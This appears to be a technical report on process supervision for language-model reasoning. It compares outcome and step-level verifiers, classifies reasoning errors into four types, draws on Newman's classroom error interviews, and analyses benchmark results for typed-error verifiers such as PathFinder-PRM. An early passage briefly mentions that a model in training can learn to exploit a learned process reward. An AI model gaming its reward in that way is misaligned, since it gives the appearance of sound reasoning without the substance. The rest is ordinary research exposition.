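# Process supervision with typed error feedback: classifying and penalising mistakes in language-model reasoning

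## Step-by-step supervision and what an error type adds

Language models usually solve a mathematics or science problem by writing out their reasoning in steps and then stating an answer. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, to train or evaluate a model, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Process supervision needs a verifier, a model or program that judges whether reasoning steps are correct. An ordinary verifier reports that a step is wrong, or how likely it is to be wrong. Some verifiers also report the type of mistake, which a training method can use to set the size of the penalty or choose a correction.

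Four types of error matter here. In a comprehension error, the model misreads the problem. In a conceptual error, it uses a wrong principle or formula. In a procedural error, it has the right idea but omits or misapplies a step of the method. In a computational error, it sets up the problem correctly but gets the arithmetic or algebra wrong.

### One problem and four wrong answers

Three pens cost $4.50. Ana buys 14 at that rate, and the shop takes 20% off the part of her bill above $15. How much does she pay?

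A correct solution might take four steps:

1. One pen costs 4.50 / 3 = $1.50.
2. Fourteen pens cost 14 × 1.50 = $21.
3. The part of the bill above $15 is $6, and 20% of that is $1.20.
4. Ana pays 21 − 1.20 = $19.80.

Each of the solutions below contains one mistake, and each mistake is of a different kind.

| Kind of error | What the solution does | First wrong step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Takes 20% off the whole bill, 21 − 4.20 | 3 | $16.80 |
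| Conceptual | Inverts the rate, 3 / 4.50, so that a pen costs about 67 cents and the bill never reaches $15 | 1 | $9.33 |
| Procedural | Works out the discounted part, 6 × 0.8, and reports it without adding back the $15 | 4 | $4.80 |
| Computational | Gets 20 from 14 × 1.50, then correctly takes 20% off the $5 above $15 | 2 | $19.00 |

A program that checks answers compares each solution's last number with 19.80, finds no match, and gives all four solutions a zero. Partial credit for near misses would not help much, because the arithmetic slip here is off by 80 cents, while a misplaced decimal point would be the same kind of error and could be off by more than a hundred dollars.

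A model trained on that zero gets no information about which step caused it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) compares outcome supervision to a teacher who looks only at a student's final number and says "Wrong", and process supervision to one who points to the mistake on line 3.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

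Most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards alone, which check only the final answer, according to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026). The reasons are practical. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse, but reliable and hard to game when the checker is trustworthy. Process rewards are denser, but they normally come from a learned model, which can be biased or badly calibrated and which the model in training can learn to exploit. They also require someone or something to label every step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts the average solution at 7.1 steps in one widely used test set and 13.4 in another.

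Outcome supervision also rewards bad reasoning that ends in the right answer, and this happens much more often on harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts read solutions in which open-weight models reached the correct answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of these solutions on grade-school problems and in 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. The models date from 2024 and stronger ones may do better, but the trend with difficulty held for every model in the sample.

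*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. One model imitated worked solutions written by people, which counts as process supervision because every step has a target. Another learned only from whether its final answers were right. The two models got similar shares of final answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. Among the problems each model answered correctly, 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% for the model that learned from answers. These last two figures are noisy. They fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if only errors that both raters marked are counted, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if errors that either rater marked are counted.

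Six months later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder competition problems and collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels for single steps. Labellers gave a step 1 if it was correct and made progress, 0 if it was acceptable but doubtful or unhelpful, and −1 if it was wrong or unreasonable. A verifier trained on these labels picked out correct solutions from a large pool more reliably than one trained on final answers. Many later studies reuse the dataset. Its labels don't record the type of error, so the inverted rate and the bad multiplication in Ana's problem would both get −1.

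### What counts as a step

Step-by-step supervision requires dividing a language model's continuous output into steps, but *TRACES* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of a reasoning step. It lists the main ways to divide the text: by token or sentence, at a delimiter such as a blank line, at special markers the model inserts as it writes, or by having a model divide it afterwards. Delimiters are the most common choice.

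Blank lines are a rough guide to where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. When Zheng and colleagues gathered solutions from twelve models for the ProcessBench test set, they found that some models split their text into fragments too short to express a complete thought, while others put several steps in one long paragraph. They removed all the line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded any solution whose final answer changed during the reformatting.

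How a solution is divided into steps especially affects error types. Suppose a solution to Ana's problem did the multiplication and the discount in one paragraph, treated as a single step, and got both wrong, one through bad arithmetic and the other through misreading. A verifier that assigns one type per step could record only one of the two errors.

### What a verifier returns

The most common kind of verifier is the process reward model, or PRM, which is trained to give each step a numerical score, usually between 0 and 1, based on the problem and all the steps so far. Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the computational solution above scores of 0.97, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90. Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which here gives about 0.07. Xiao and Zhu describe taking the minimum, which is 0.10, or the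 average, which is about 0.7 and largely hides the mistake.

The number's meaning depends on how the developers obtained their training labels. With human labels, it estimates the chance that the step is correct. Many PRMs learn from automatic labels instead. A model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that such a score reflects what happens after the step and not whether the step is right. The objection seems sound. If a step says that 14 × 1.50 is 20 and most continuations correct the error, the wrong step gets a high score.

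Other verifiers reason in text before giving labels, such as the language model in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which labels each step of a solution and the outcome. A calculator or compiler can also serve as a verifier when a step is something it can run, and the result is then pass or fail.

### Why labels often stop at the first error

Step 3 of the computational solution calculates that the part of the bill above $15 is $5, and that 20% of that is $1. This follows from the $20 in step 2 but is false given what Ana actually bought. Jia and colleagues count a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it, and they point out that once an error has occurred, the correctness of any later step taken alone is no longer well defined. They therefore label prefixes, meaning the solution up to and including a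 given step. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too. Under that definition, process reward modelling amounts to finding the first error, the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. ProcessBench tests whether a model can locate that step or recognise that there is none.

Another reason to stop at the first mistake is cost. Lightman and colleagues observe that, without an answer key, a person checking whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labelling the steps up to that point adds little expense. Uesato and colleagues also asked annotators only for the first major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect.

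The convention does not record a second, independent mistake or a later step in which the model corrects its error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) aims to fix this omission for models that revisit their own work.

Labellers also don't all agree on what counts as the first error. Suppose a solution to Ana's problem opens with "her bill is over $15, so the discount applies", before working out any bill. The claim is true but not yet justified. *LeanPRM* (2026), which derives its labels from the proof checker Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference, but does not test the explanation directly. At three successive points in training, the verifier flagged an error earlier than the reference label in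 158, 236 and then 379 cases. This fits the explanation, but would also fit a verifier that was becoming too quick to flag errors.

The choice of convention can change the type of the first error as well as its location. If the solution with the premature opening went on to multiply 14 by 1.50 and get 20, its first error would be a skipped step under one convention and an arithmetic slip under the other.

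### A score, a type and an explanation

Verifiers differ in how much they return about a wrong step. Take the line "14 × 1.50 = 20".

An ordinary PRM gives a mistaken step a score, say 0.10. Training can use the score to make that step less likely, and a search procedure can use it to abandon the solution. But the inverted rate in the conceptual solution might also score 0.10, so the score doesn't distinguish the two mistakes.

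A verifier can attach an error type to the score. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built a PRM that reads each step twice. On the first reading, it predicts whether the step contains a "math" error (bad arithmetic, a misapplied formula or an invalid implication) and whether it contains a "consistency" error (a conflict with the question or with earlier steps). On the second, it scores the step given those two labels. The bad multiplication would fail on math, pass on consistency and receive a low score. The inverted rate would most likely get the same result, because the two labels don't distinguish conceptual errors from computational ones. To train the model, the team had another language model assign error types to the steps that PRM800K marks −1.

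The results suggest that most of the benefit came from looking for errors before scoring, and little from telling the two kinds of error apart. On PRMBench, a test of how well verifiers detect subtle errors, the full model scored 67.7. It scored 67.3 without separate categories for the two kinds, and 64.9 without the separate error-detection stage. These results cover only one two-way split and its effect on detection, so they don't show how useful error types might be for deciding penalties or corrections.

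The fullest feedback gives an error type and an explanation. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on physics problems with GPT-4o as the verifier. GPT-4o compares a solution with the reference solution and returns the number of the first wrong step, an error category and a sentence or so of explanation. For Ana's bill, the feedback might be "step 2, calculation error, 14 × 1.50 is 21, not 20". A prompt in *NeuReasoner* (2026) instructs the verifier to return much the same feedback, but to quote the wrong sentence instead of giving a step number.

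Jaiswal and colleagues put an explanation of the error directly into the prompt for a second attempt. The error's type determines whether the model gets an instruction to reread the problem, a relevant formula, or the output of a short program. The type doesn't affect their reward, which depends only on how far the solution got before its first error. Other methods give each type its own penalty weight, which sets how much an error of that type lowers the reward. An error type can therefore change the correction, the penalty or both, and evidence that one use works doesn't show that the other does.

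Each addition is also something else the verifier can get wrong. Experts often disagree even about where an error is. Among the Omni-MATH solutions marked as containing an error in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on its location in only 47.8% of cases, although they had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and could see the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues did not also ask them to name the type of error, citing "the intractability of intentional categorization".

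## The four kinds of error and where the distinctions come from

Error types are only useful if two people labelling the same wrong step would choose the same type. One way to make the choice definite is to give each type its own test, based on what change would repair the solution.

- For a comprehension error, rewrite the problem to match the model's apparent reading. If the solution is then correct, the model misread the problem.
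- For a conceptual error, write out the general rule behind the step and check whether it is true and covers this case.
- For a procedural error, add, move or redo a step, without changing any rule or any reading of the problem, and see whether that repairs the solution.
- For a computational error, evaluate the written expression again with a calculator, carry the new value forward and see whether the answer comes out right.

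Each of the four wrong answers to Ana's pen problem passes the test for its own type, but most also pass the test for another. The solution that reached $16.80 took 20% off the whole $21 instead of the part above $15. If the shop's offer were "20% off any bill above $15", $16.80 would be right, so this looks like a comprehension error. But it also looks like a conceptual error, because the step relies on a general rule that is false here, that a threshold discount covers the full amount once the total passes the threshold. A labeller could probably tell which error it was if the solution had restated the offer before using it, but not from the line "21 × 0.8 = 16.80" alone.

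The comprehension test is also too broad. The answer of $4.80, which left out the first $15, is correct if the question is what Ana pays for the discounted part. Even the inverted rate is correct if the shop sells four and a half pens for $3. A labeller therefore has to judge whether anyone would plausibly read the problem in a way that makes the answer correct.

A calculator can correct a computational error without revealing its cause, even though such errors seem the easiest to identify. The IRIS Center's *Error Analysis for Mathematics*, a training page for teachers from Vanderbilt University, includes a worksheet on which a pupil called Cole got 11 of 25 problems wrong. All 11 are subtractions that need borrowing, and Cole seems to apply the same wrong rule throughout, taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. One of his answers, 47 − 39 = 12, would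 look like a slip on its own. A verifier that checks one solution at a time would not have the other errors to compare it with.

### Newman's interviews

Mathematics educators dealt with this ambiguity by asking the pupil. In the mid-1970s M. Anne Newman, an Australian language educator, developed an interview to find out why a pupil got a written problem wrong. Ellerton and Clements (1992) describe its five stages in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"*. The pupil must read the problem, comprehend it, transform it into a suitable method, apply the process skills the method needs, and encode the answer in an acceptable written form. The interviewer asks the pupil to read the question aloud, say what it is asking, name a method, show and explain the working, and write down the answer. The error usually takes the name of the first stage the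 pupil fails.

This would settle the $16.80 case. A pupil who says the shop takes 20% off everything has misunderstood the offer, while one who describes the offer correctly but discounts the whole bill has gone wrong at a later stage. A researcher could ask a language model the same questions, but its reply would be new text written after the error and might not reflect what caused it.

Newman's stages only partly match the four error types. Reading and comprehension correspond to comprehension errors, and process skills cover computational errors and many procedural ones. Transformation, the choice of a method, falls between conceptual and procedural, and no stage is specifically for conceptual errors. Ellerton and Clements reproduce an interview with an 11-year-old Malaysian girl about a problem in which she had eaten a quarter of a pizza and her brother two-thirds. She had answered "All"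 when asked how much they had eaten. She knew that she had to find a total by adding, but she then drew a pizza, marked off a quarter and labelled two more parts as thirds. Ellerton and Clements classify this as a transformation error. A labeller using the four types might well call it conceptual, because the girl seems to misunderstand what a third is.

Newman also had a category outside the sequence, carelessness, for errors that pupils corrected when the interviewer asked them to do the problem again. Careless errors can occur at any stage. The four error types describe what went wrong in a solution but not whether the same solver would repeat the error, so they don't identify careless errors.

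The interviews showed that pupils often went wrong before they began calculating. In the five studies from Asia and Papua New Guinea that Ellerton and Clements combine, 61% of first breakdowns came at reading, comprehension or transformation, and only 22% at process skills. The proportions varied with age, and among Melbourne pupils in grades 10 and 11, only about 15% of first errors came at those three early stages.

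They varied even more with the question. Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, gave 24 questions to 206 Year 7 students in Malaysia and Australia and interviewed them about their errors. One question asked how many boys were in a room of 20 children if there were four more girls than boys. Transformation accounted for 78% of the Malaysian errors and 86% of the Australian errors on this question, and process skills accounted for none. On the subtraction 940 − 586, none of the Australian errors were in transformation, while 35% were in process skills and 40% were careless. A table of error types therefore describes the test at least as much as the people who took it, and the same caution applies to language models.

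Some schools still use Newman's method. White's *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* describes its revival in New South Wales, where teachers use the five prompts to diagnose errors and plan lessons.

### Conceptual and procedural knowledge

The distinction between conceptual and procedural errors comes from research on how children learn mathematics. Conceptual knowledge is an understanding of principles, and procedural knowledge is the ability to carry out the steps of a method. Psychologists have long debated which of the two develops first and whether each helps the other.

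The debate has been hard to settle partly because conceptual and procedural knowledge are hard to measure separately. Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, point out that different kinds of knowledge only show up "intertwined in behavior". A child who solves an equation may understand it, have memorised the steps, or both. Schneider and Stern used four measures of each kind of knowledge at three points in time. Depending on which pair of measures they compared, the same children's results supported concepts developing first, procedures developing first, or each feeding the other. If the measures had been good, the choice of pair should have mattered less. Schneider and Stern had also described the lack of valid measures as an obstacle to testing theories of learning in *Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge of a Mathematics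 Problem*.

Some evidence does support separating conceptual from procedural knowledge. Researchers in Germany had experts help sort test items into a conceptual and a procedural scale. The answers of 235 students in grades 8 and 9 fitted a model with two separate kinds of knowledge better than a model with one. It seems that careful test design can separate the two, at least for some topics, but that one cannot assume it will.

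Someone labelling a language model's mistake has much less evidence than these psychologists had, often a single solution that wasn't designed to reveal the cause of an error. The labeller can partly avoid this problem by treating the type as a description of the text rather than of the model's knowledge. Multiplying again repairs "14 × 1.50 = 20", whatever caused it. Such a description may be enough for setting a penalty, but it is less satisfactory for choosing a correction, because a model that misread the shop's offer needs different help from one with a false belief about discounts.

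### How schemes for language models divide the errors

Researchers classify language-model errors in different ways. The physics training system of Jaiswal and colleagues uses three types: miscomprehension, conceptual misapplication and calculation error. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) uses five types, adding to those three reasoning errors, such as an invalid inference or a bad plan built from correct concepts, and output errors, such as endless repetition or a missing answer box.

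In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) seek error types that exclude one another. They compare three older lists, with nine, five and nine categories, and object that the categories overlap. Their scheme borrows from first-order logic, in which a conclusion follows from premises by rules. It has labels for false premises, false rules and calculator errors, and a fourth for badly formatted answers.

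Other schemes have fewer types. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate logical from non-logical errors. *Beyond the First Error* separates operation errors from conceptual errors in its training for human annotators. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, code each wrong step as a procedural error, a conceptual error or an impasse, where the solver cannot go on.

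The table shows the category that each scheme's definitions suggest for each of the four types.

| Scheme | Comprehension | Conceptual | Procedural | Computational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Miscomprehension | Conceptual | No category | Calculation |
| Barua and colleagues | Comprehension | Conceptual | Reasoning (closest match) | Calculation |
| Samineni and colleagues | False premise | False rule | False rule | Calculator error |
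| Shrestha and colleagues | Logical | Logical | Logical | Non-logical |
| *Beyond the First Error* | Conceptual | Conceptual | Unclear | Operation |
| Zhang and Graf | Conceptual | Conceptual | Unclear, probably conceptual | Procedural |

The schemes agree most on the computational column and least on the procedural one. They all separate arithmetic mistakes from mistakes of understanding, although some group other slips with the arithmetic. An omitted step, however, has no category in the physics scheme, is a logical error for Shrestha and colleagues, and is a false rule for Samineni and colleagues. Two of the three older lists in their comparison had a separate category for a missing step, but it disappeared when they reduced the number of types.

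Different schemes also use the same names differently. Zhang and Graf use "procedural error" for a mistake in transcription, arithmetic or symbol manipulation that involves no misunderstanding. Most of these count as computational errors in this report. Samineni and colleagues treat "conceptual misunderstanding" as a kind of false premise. Their example, reading "4 vacations per year" as four vacations in total, would be a comprehension error here.

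Suppose a solution to Ana's problem copies 14 pens as 41. Jaiswal and colleagues count misread quantities as miscomprehension. Zhang and Graf classify transcription mistakes as procedural, while Shrestha and colleagues classify miscopied numbers as non-logical errors, along with bad arithmetic. If a training method gave computational errors a small penalty, whether this mistake received that penalty would depend on the classification scheme.

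Error categories can overlap even in a scheme designed to keep them separate. Samineni and colleagues' labelling prompt includes a survey problem in which 40% of 200 students like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. The sample solution adds 80 and 60 to get 140, without subtracting the 40 students who like both. The prompt labels this a false rule, because simple addition is the wrong operation for overlapping groups. But the error also fits the prompt's description of a false premise, which includes ignoring important given information, because the solution ignores the 20%.

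Shrestha and colleagues avoid such judgements by running code. When a solution's answer is wrong, GPT-4o translates its reasoning into a Python program. If running the program gives the right answer, the error is classified as non-logical; otherwise, it is classified as logical. GPT-4o sees the numbers from the problem so that it can correct miscopied ones, but not the full text, because when it did, it tended to repair the flawed reasoning as well. A manual check of 200 responses found 197 correctly classified. This is essentially the calculator test from the start of the section. It is reliable, but it gives the same label to a misreading, a wrong formula and a skipped step.

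In the test, the team took 100 grade-school problems and replaced the numbers with larger ones. Logical errors became more common in every model except GPT-4o, even though the required reasoning stayed the same. Across the other eight models, the increase was up to 14 percentage points between the smallest and largest numbers. Harder arithmetic seems to lead to more reasoning errors, so the types can have separate labels without being independent in practice.

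### When a solution contains several errors

Many wrong solutions contain more than one mistake, so a scheme that allows only one label per solution needs a rule for choosing it. Suppose a solution to Ana's problem gets 20 for 14 × 1.50 in step 2, then takes 20% off the whole bill in step 3, for an answer of $16. The first mistake is a computational error, and we will treat the second as a comprehension error.

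Under a method that labels the first wrong step, this solution's error is computational. Jaiswal and colleagues use this method in training, and when more than one type fits the step, they apply a fixed priority order of miscomprehension, then conceptual, then calculation. If both mistakes were in a single line, the label would be miscomprehension. Newman also classifies by the first breakdown, but she means first in the order of her stages, not on the page. A pupil who could not explain the discount would get the label comprehension, even though the multiplication went wrong earlier.

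Barua and colleagues ask Gemini 2.5 Pro to pick the mistake that contributed most to the wrong answer. Correcting only the multiplication gives $16.80, which is three dollars too low, while correcting only the discount gives $19.00, which is 80 cents too low. The misreading therefore looks more critical, but the prompt gives no rule for weighing mistakes against each other, and both need correcting to reach the right answer. Under the code test of Shrestha and colleagues, the error is logical because the program would still return $16.80. They say their logical category can include solutions that also have arithmetic errors. Samineni and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to return every label that applies, which would give two here, although the human-labelled solutions they test it on have at most one error label each.

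The choice of rule can change the totals. If a hundred solutions all contained this pair of mistakes, computational errors would be all of the labels under the first-step rule, none under the code test, and half if every mistake counted. Rules that put calculation errors last, or let a reasoning error override them, give only a minimum for how often models miscalculate.

It is not always clear which rule produced a published figure. Jaiswal and colleagues had people sort the errors in wrong physics solutions after training. For the smallest Llama model with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the shares are 22.3% miscomprehension, 89.7% conceptual and 55.0% calculation, which sum to 167%, so a solution could evidently count under more than one type. But for one of the other models, the three shares sum to exactly 100%.

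Barua and colleagues give each solution one label, so their percentages are easier to interpret. They sampled a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's wrong answers to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The problems were in nine languages other than English. When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of the errors were reasoning errors, 21.4% were conceptual errors and 0.7% were output errors. Comprehension and calculation errors together made up the remaining 30% or so. When the model reasoned in the language of the problem, reasoning errors fell to 34.4% and output errors rose to 11.3%. The fall in reasoning errors does not mean that the model reasoned better, because its accuracy was much lower and a solution that collapses into repetition may never get far enough to contain a faulty inference.

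The largest category in that study fits the four types worst. It includes bad plans built from correct concepts, which are close to procedural errors, and invalid inferences, such as concluding "if B then A" from "if A then B", which could just as well be conceptual errors.

### Coding four models step by step

Zhang and Graf label each step separately, so they do not have to choose one error for the whole solution. They mark a step as conditionally correct if it is right given the steps before it, so one early mistake does not cause every later step to be marked wrong. By their definitions, step 2 of the $16 solution would be a procedural error and step 3 a conceptual one.

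They tested four models on three kinds of problem they expected to be difficult: multiplying two five-digit numbers, finding two two-digit numbers from their sum and product, and finding whole numbers x and y that satisfy an equation such as 2x³ = 5y². Each model attempted ten problems of each kind, three times each. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 30.

| Model | Multiplication | Sum and product | Whole-number equations |
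|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 25 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28 | 30 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| OpenAI o1 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

The team coded only the combinations of model and problem type that had produced wrong answers. Most steps were conditionally correct, and procedural errors were the most common kind of error. GPT-4o made the most procedural errors, in multiplication and the whole-number equations. Conceptual errors stood out in the equations for GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models.

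The procedural errors in this result are mostly miscalculations rather than skipped or misordered steps. In multiplication, the models often went wrong in the last step, when adding up the partial products. The choice of problems also made such errors likely, since a third of the test was long multiplication without a calculator. The interviews with Year 7 students showed the same effect, with subtraction questions producing slips and word problems producing errors of method. Barua and colleagues found that reasoning errors dominate, rather than procedural ones. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in their problems, models, categories and rules for choosing a label.

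OpenAI's o1 labelled the steps, and a human expert checked 70 of them from the multiplication problems. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.737 between the expert and o1, and 0.366 between the expert and GPT-4o. The expert saw the model's label before judging it, which probably raised both figures.

Some solutions had a wrong final answer but no clear error coded in any step. Zhang and Graf suggest that small numerical inaccuracies slipped in because the models predict text instead of calculating. If so, these were computational errors missed in the labelling, and the true share of such errors is higher than Zhang and Graf counted.

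## How a verifier detects and classifies an error, and how often it is right

A verifier that reports error types is usually either a general-purpose language model following a prompt or a smaller model trained to output labels. The prompted model can explain its verdict, while the trained model returns only labels and a score but needs much less computation per step.

### A prompted verifier

The physics system of Jaiswal and colleagues uses a prompted verifier. It works as follows:

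1. The team fine-tunes a small model on 2,494 worked solutions, so that it learns to write in a fixed layout with seven tagged parts, such as "principle", "substitution" and "calculation". A program can then count the steps.
2. GPT-4o compares the small model's solution with the reference and returns the first wrong step, its type and an explanation, in a format that a program can read. A step number of zero means it found no error.
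3. The small model gets feedback and writes a second solution, which GPT-4o checks in the same way.

The solution to Ana's problem that reached $16.80 takes 20% of $21 in step 3, where the reference takes 20% of $6. GPT-4o should therefore return step 3. It would then have to classify the error, which could be a misreading or a false belief about discounts. Under the system's priority order, miscomprehension takes precedence when both types fit.

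The reference solution makes a mistake easier to find, but a correct solution that uses another method also departs from it, so GPT-4o has to tell a different method from a wrong one. The paper's kappas of 0.75 to 0.89 measure agreement between human evaluators scoring steps, not how often GPT-4o picks the right error type. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that the trained model's accuracy would not reveal systematic misclassification by GPT-4o.

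Other prompted systems add more checks to the model's judgement. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of matrix calculations, first applies two fixed rules. It classifies an error as a sign error if the wrong number differs from the right one only in sign, and it classifies a solution as cut off if there is no final answer. For the remaining cases, one model pass finds the first wrong step, a second pass tries to refute that finding, and a third resolves disagreements.

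### A trained verifier, PathFinder-PRM

PathFinder-PRM is the verifier from Pala and colleagues that looks for "math" and "consistency" errors before it scores a step. Let Q be the problem, P the previous steps and s the current step. An ordinary PRM computes a reward R directly:

R = PRM(Q, P, s)

PathFinder-PRM runs the same network twice. The first pass gives a math label M and a consistency label C, and the second gives the reward:

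M, C = PathFinder(Q, P, s)

R = PathFinder(Q, P, s, M, C)

In the first pass, the input ends with two blanks, one for each label, and the model fills both at once, each with a plus or a minus. Pala and colleagues avoided filling them one after the other so that the first label could not influence the second. In the second pass, the input includes the two chosen labels and ends with a third blank, for correctness. The reward is the probability the model assigns to a plus in this third blank.

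The arithmetic in the step "21 × 0.8 = 16.80" is right, but the step conflicts with the question. The first pass should therefore give it a plus for math and a minus for consistency, and the second pass should then give it a low reward. Only the chosen labels go into the second pass, so a low-confidence label has the same effect as a high-confidence one.

A step gets a positive correctness label only if it is both free of errors and a good next move, so a low reward can mean that the step is error-free but unhelpful.

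### Where the type labels come from

The training data for PathFinder-PRM contains about 400,000 reasoning trajectories. About 345,000 came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step. The other 55,000 came from a set of solutions by a Mistral model, whose steps were labelled automatically, based on estimates of how often continuations of a step reach the right answer.

PRM800K has no error types, so Pala and colleagues had to add them. Steps that people had labelled 1 got a plus for math, consistency and correctness, while steps labelled 0 got a minus for correctness and a plus for the other two. For steps labelled −1, they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to judge math, consistency and efficiency, and instructed it to fault only one of the three where possible. They then discarded any −1 step in which that model found no fault. They filtered the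 Mistral data similarly, keeping a step only if the labelling model's judgement of whether it had a fault matched the automatic label.

This filter checks that a fault exists, but not that the labelling model classified it correctly. If the model had called "14 × 1.50 = 20" a consistency error, the example would have stayed in the training data. A wrong step that the model criticised only for inefficiency would also have stayed.

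*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to expect such mix-ups. It started with separate labels for "mathematical error" and "logical inconsistency", which are close to PathFinder-PRM's two types, but merged them for evaluation because models confused them so often. Pala and colleagues' benchmarks score only PathFinder-PRM's final verdict on each step, so they do not test whether its math and consistency labels are right.

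### Whether separating the two types helped

To test the design, Pala and colleagues trained one version that uses a single general error label instead of the two types, and another that scores each step without first looking for errors.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| One general error label, then a score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
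| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on PRMBench comes from looking for errors first, but on ProcessBench the whole gain depends on having two error types. There, the version with one general label does slightly worse than the version that only scores, while the two-type version beats the one-label version on all four parts by 1.5 to 3.6 points. This is the paper's best evidence that the types themselves are useful, but each version has only one score, with no error bars, and differences of this size could partly be chance variation between training runs.

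The guided search result looks like the most practical of the three because it measures whether the verifier helps another model solve problems. For each step, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generates eight candidates and the verifier picks the one with the highest reward, until the solution is complete. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on each benchmark. The last column gives the results for majority voting without a verifier, which takes the most common answer from eight full solutions by the Qwen model.

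| Benchmark | Two types | One label | Difference | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | +6.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC23 | 62.5 | 52.5 | +10.0 | 57.5 |
| MATH | 78.8 | 80.4 | −1.6 | 79.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 36.5 | 35.5 | +1.0 | 47.0 |
| College MATH | 55.0 | 53.5 | +1.5 | 41.5 |
| Minerva MATH | 36.7 | 37.5 | −0.8 | 42.7 |
| Average | 48.3 | 45.4 | +2.9 | 48.0 |

Almost all of the gain comes from AIME24 and AMC23, two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. Averaged over the other four benchmarks, the two versions scored nearly the same, 51.8 and 51.7. The two-type version solved six AIME problems instead of four, and 25 AMC problems instead of 21. These six extra problems are too few to show that error types improve search.

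PathFinder-PRM also barely beats majority voting, and only because of College MATH. Without that benchmark, PathFinder-PRM averages 46.9 and majority voting 49.4. All versions of PathFinder-PRM score between 53.5 and 55.0 on College MATH, while the nine other verifiers score between 35.5 and 41.0. PathFinder-PRM's scores even exceed 47.5%, the share of College MATH problems for which at least one of eight ordinary samples is right. The version without any error labels has the same advantage, so the error types can't explain it. Pala and colleagues took the baseline scores from another group's paper, so a difference in grading or set-up seems a likelier cause.

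### Whether a step is wrong, and which step is wrong first

A verifier that reports typed errors must decide whether a step is wrong, which step is the first wrong one, and what type of error it contains. Researchers have treated these as separate tasks since at least 2024, when *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* tested each of them along with a fourth, correcting the solution. Most published accuracy figures cover only the first two tasks, and a high score on one task is weak evidence about performance on the others.

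A verifier can judge most steps correctly and still often fail to locate the first error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built logic problems in which the location of the first error is known. They started with a chain of reasoning that a symbolic prover had checked, corrupted one step, recomputed everything after it from the corrupted result, and translated the chain into ordinary language. On 100 such solutions of 7 to 10 steps, GPT-5 judged 86.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 57.5% of solutions. Gemini 3.1 scored 94.1% and 82.5% on the same two measures, and Kimi K2.5 scored 63.2% and 10.3%.

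To locate the first error, a verifier must judge every step up to and including it correctly, which explains much of the gap. If the first error is at step 4, the verifier must accept three good steps and reject the fourth. If it judges each step correctly 86.6% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right about 56% of the time. This suggests that first errors are harder to locate the later they occur.

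Judging a whole solution is easier still. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult, open-ended mathematics, scores verifiers on judging single steps, judging whole solutions and finding the first error. It describes the whole-solution task as more forgiving because a verifier can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason and still get credit.

ProcessBench measures how well a verifier answers the second question, where the first error is. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain an error and one on solutions that do not. A verifier that calls everything correct therefore scores zero, because it gets 0% on the first group despite getting 100% on the second. In the figures that Pala and colleagues collected, PathFinder-PRM scores 69.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores 73.5. The Qwen team trained its verifier on about 1.5 million automatically labelled examples.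 It was still the strongest verifier overall in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026).

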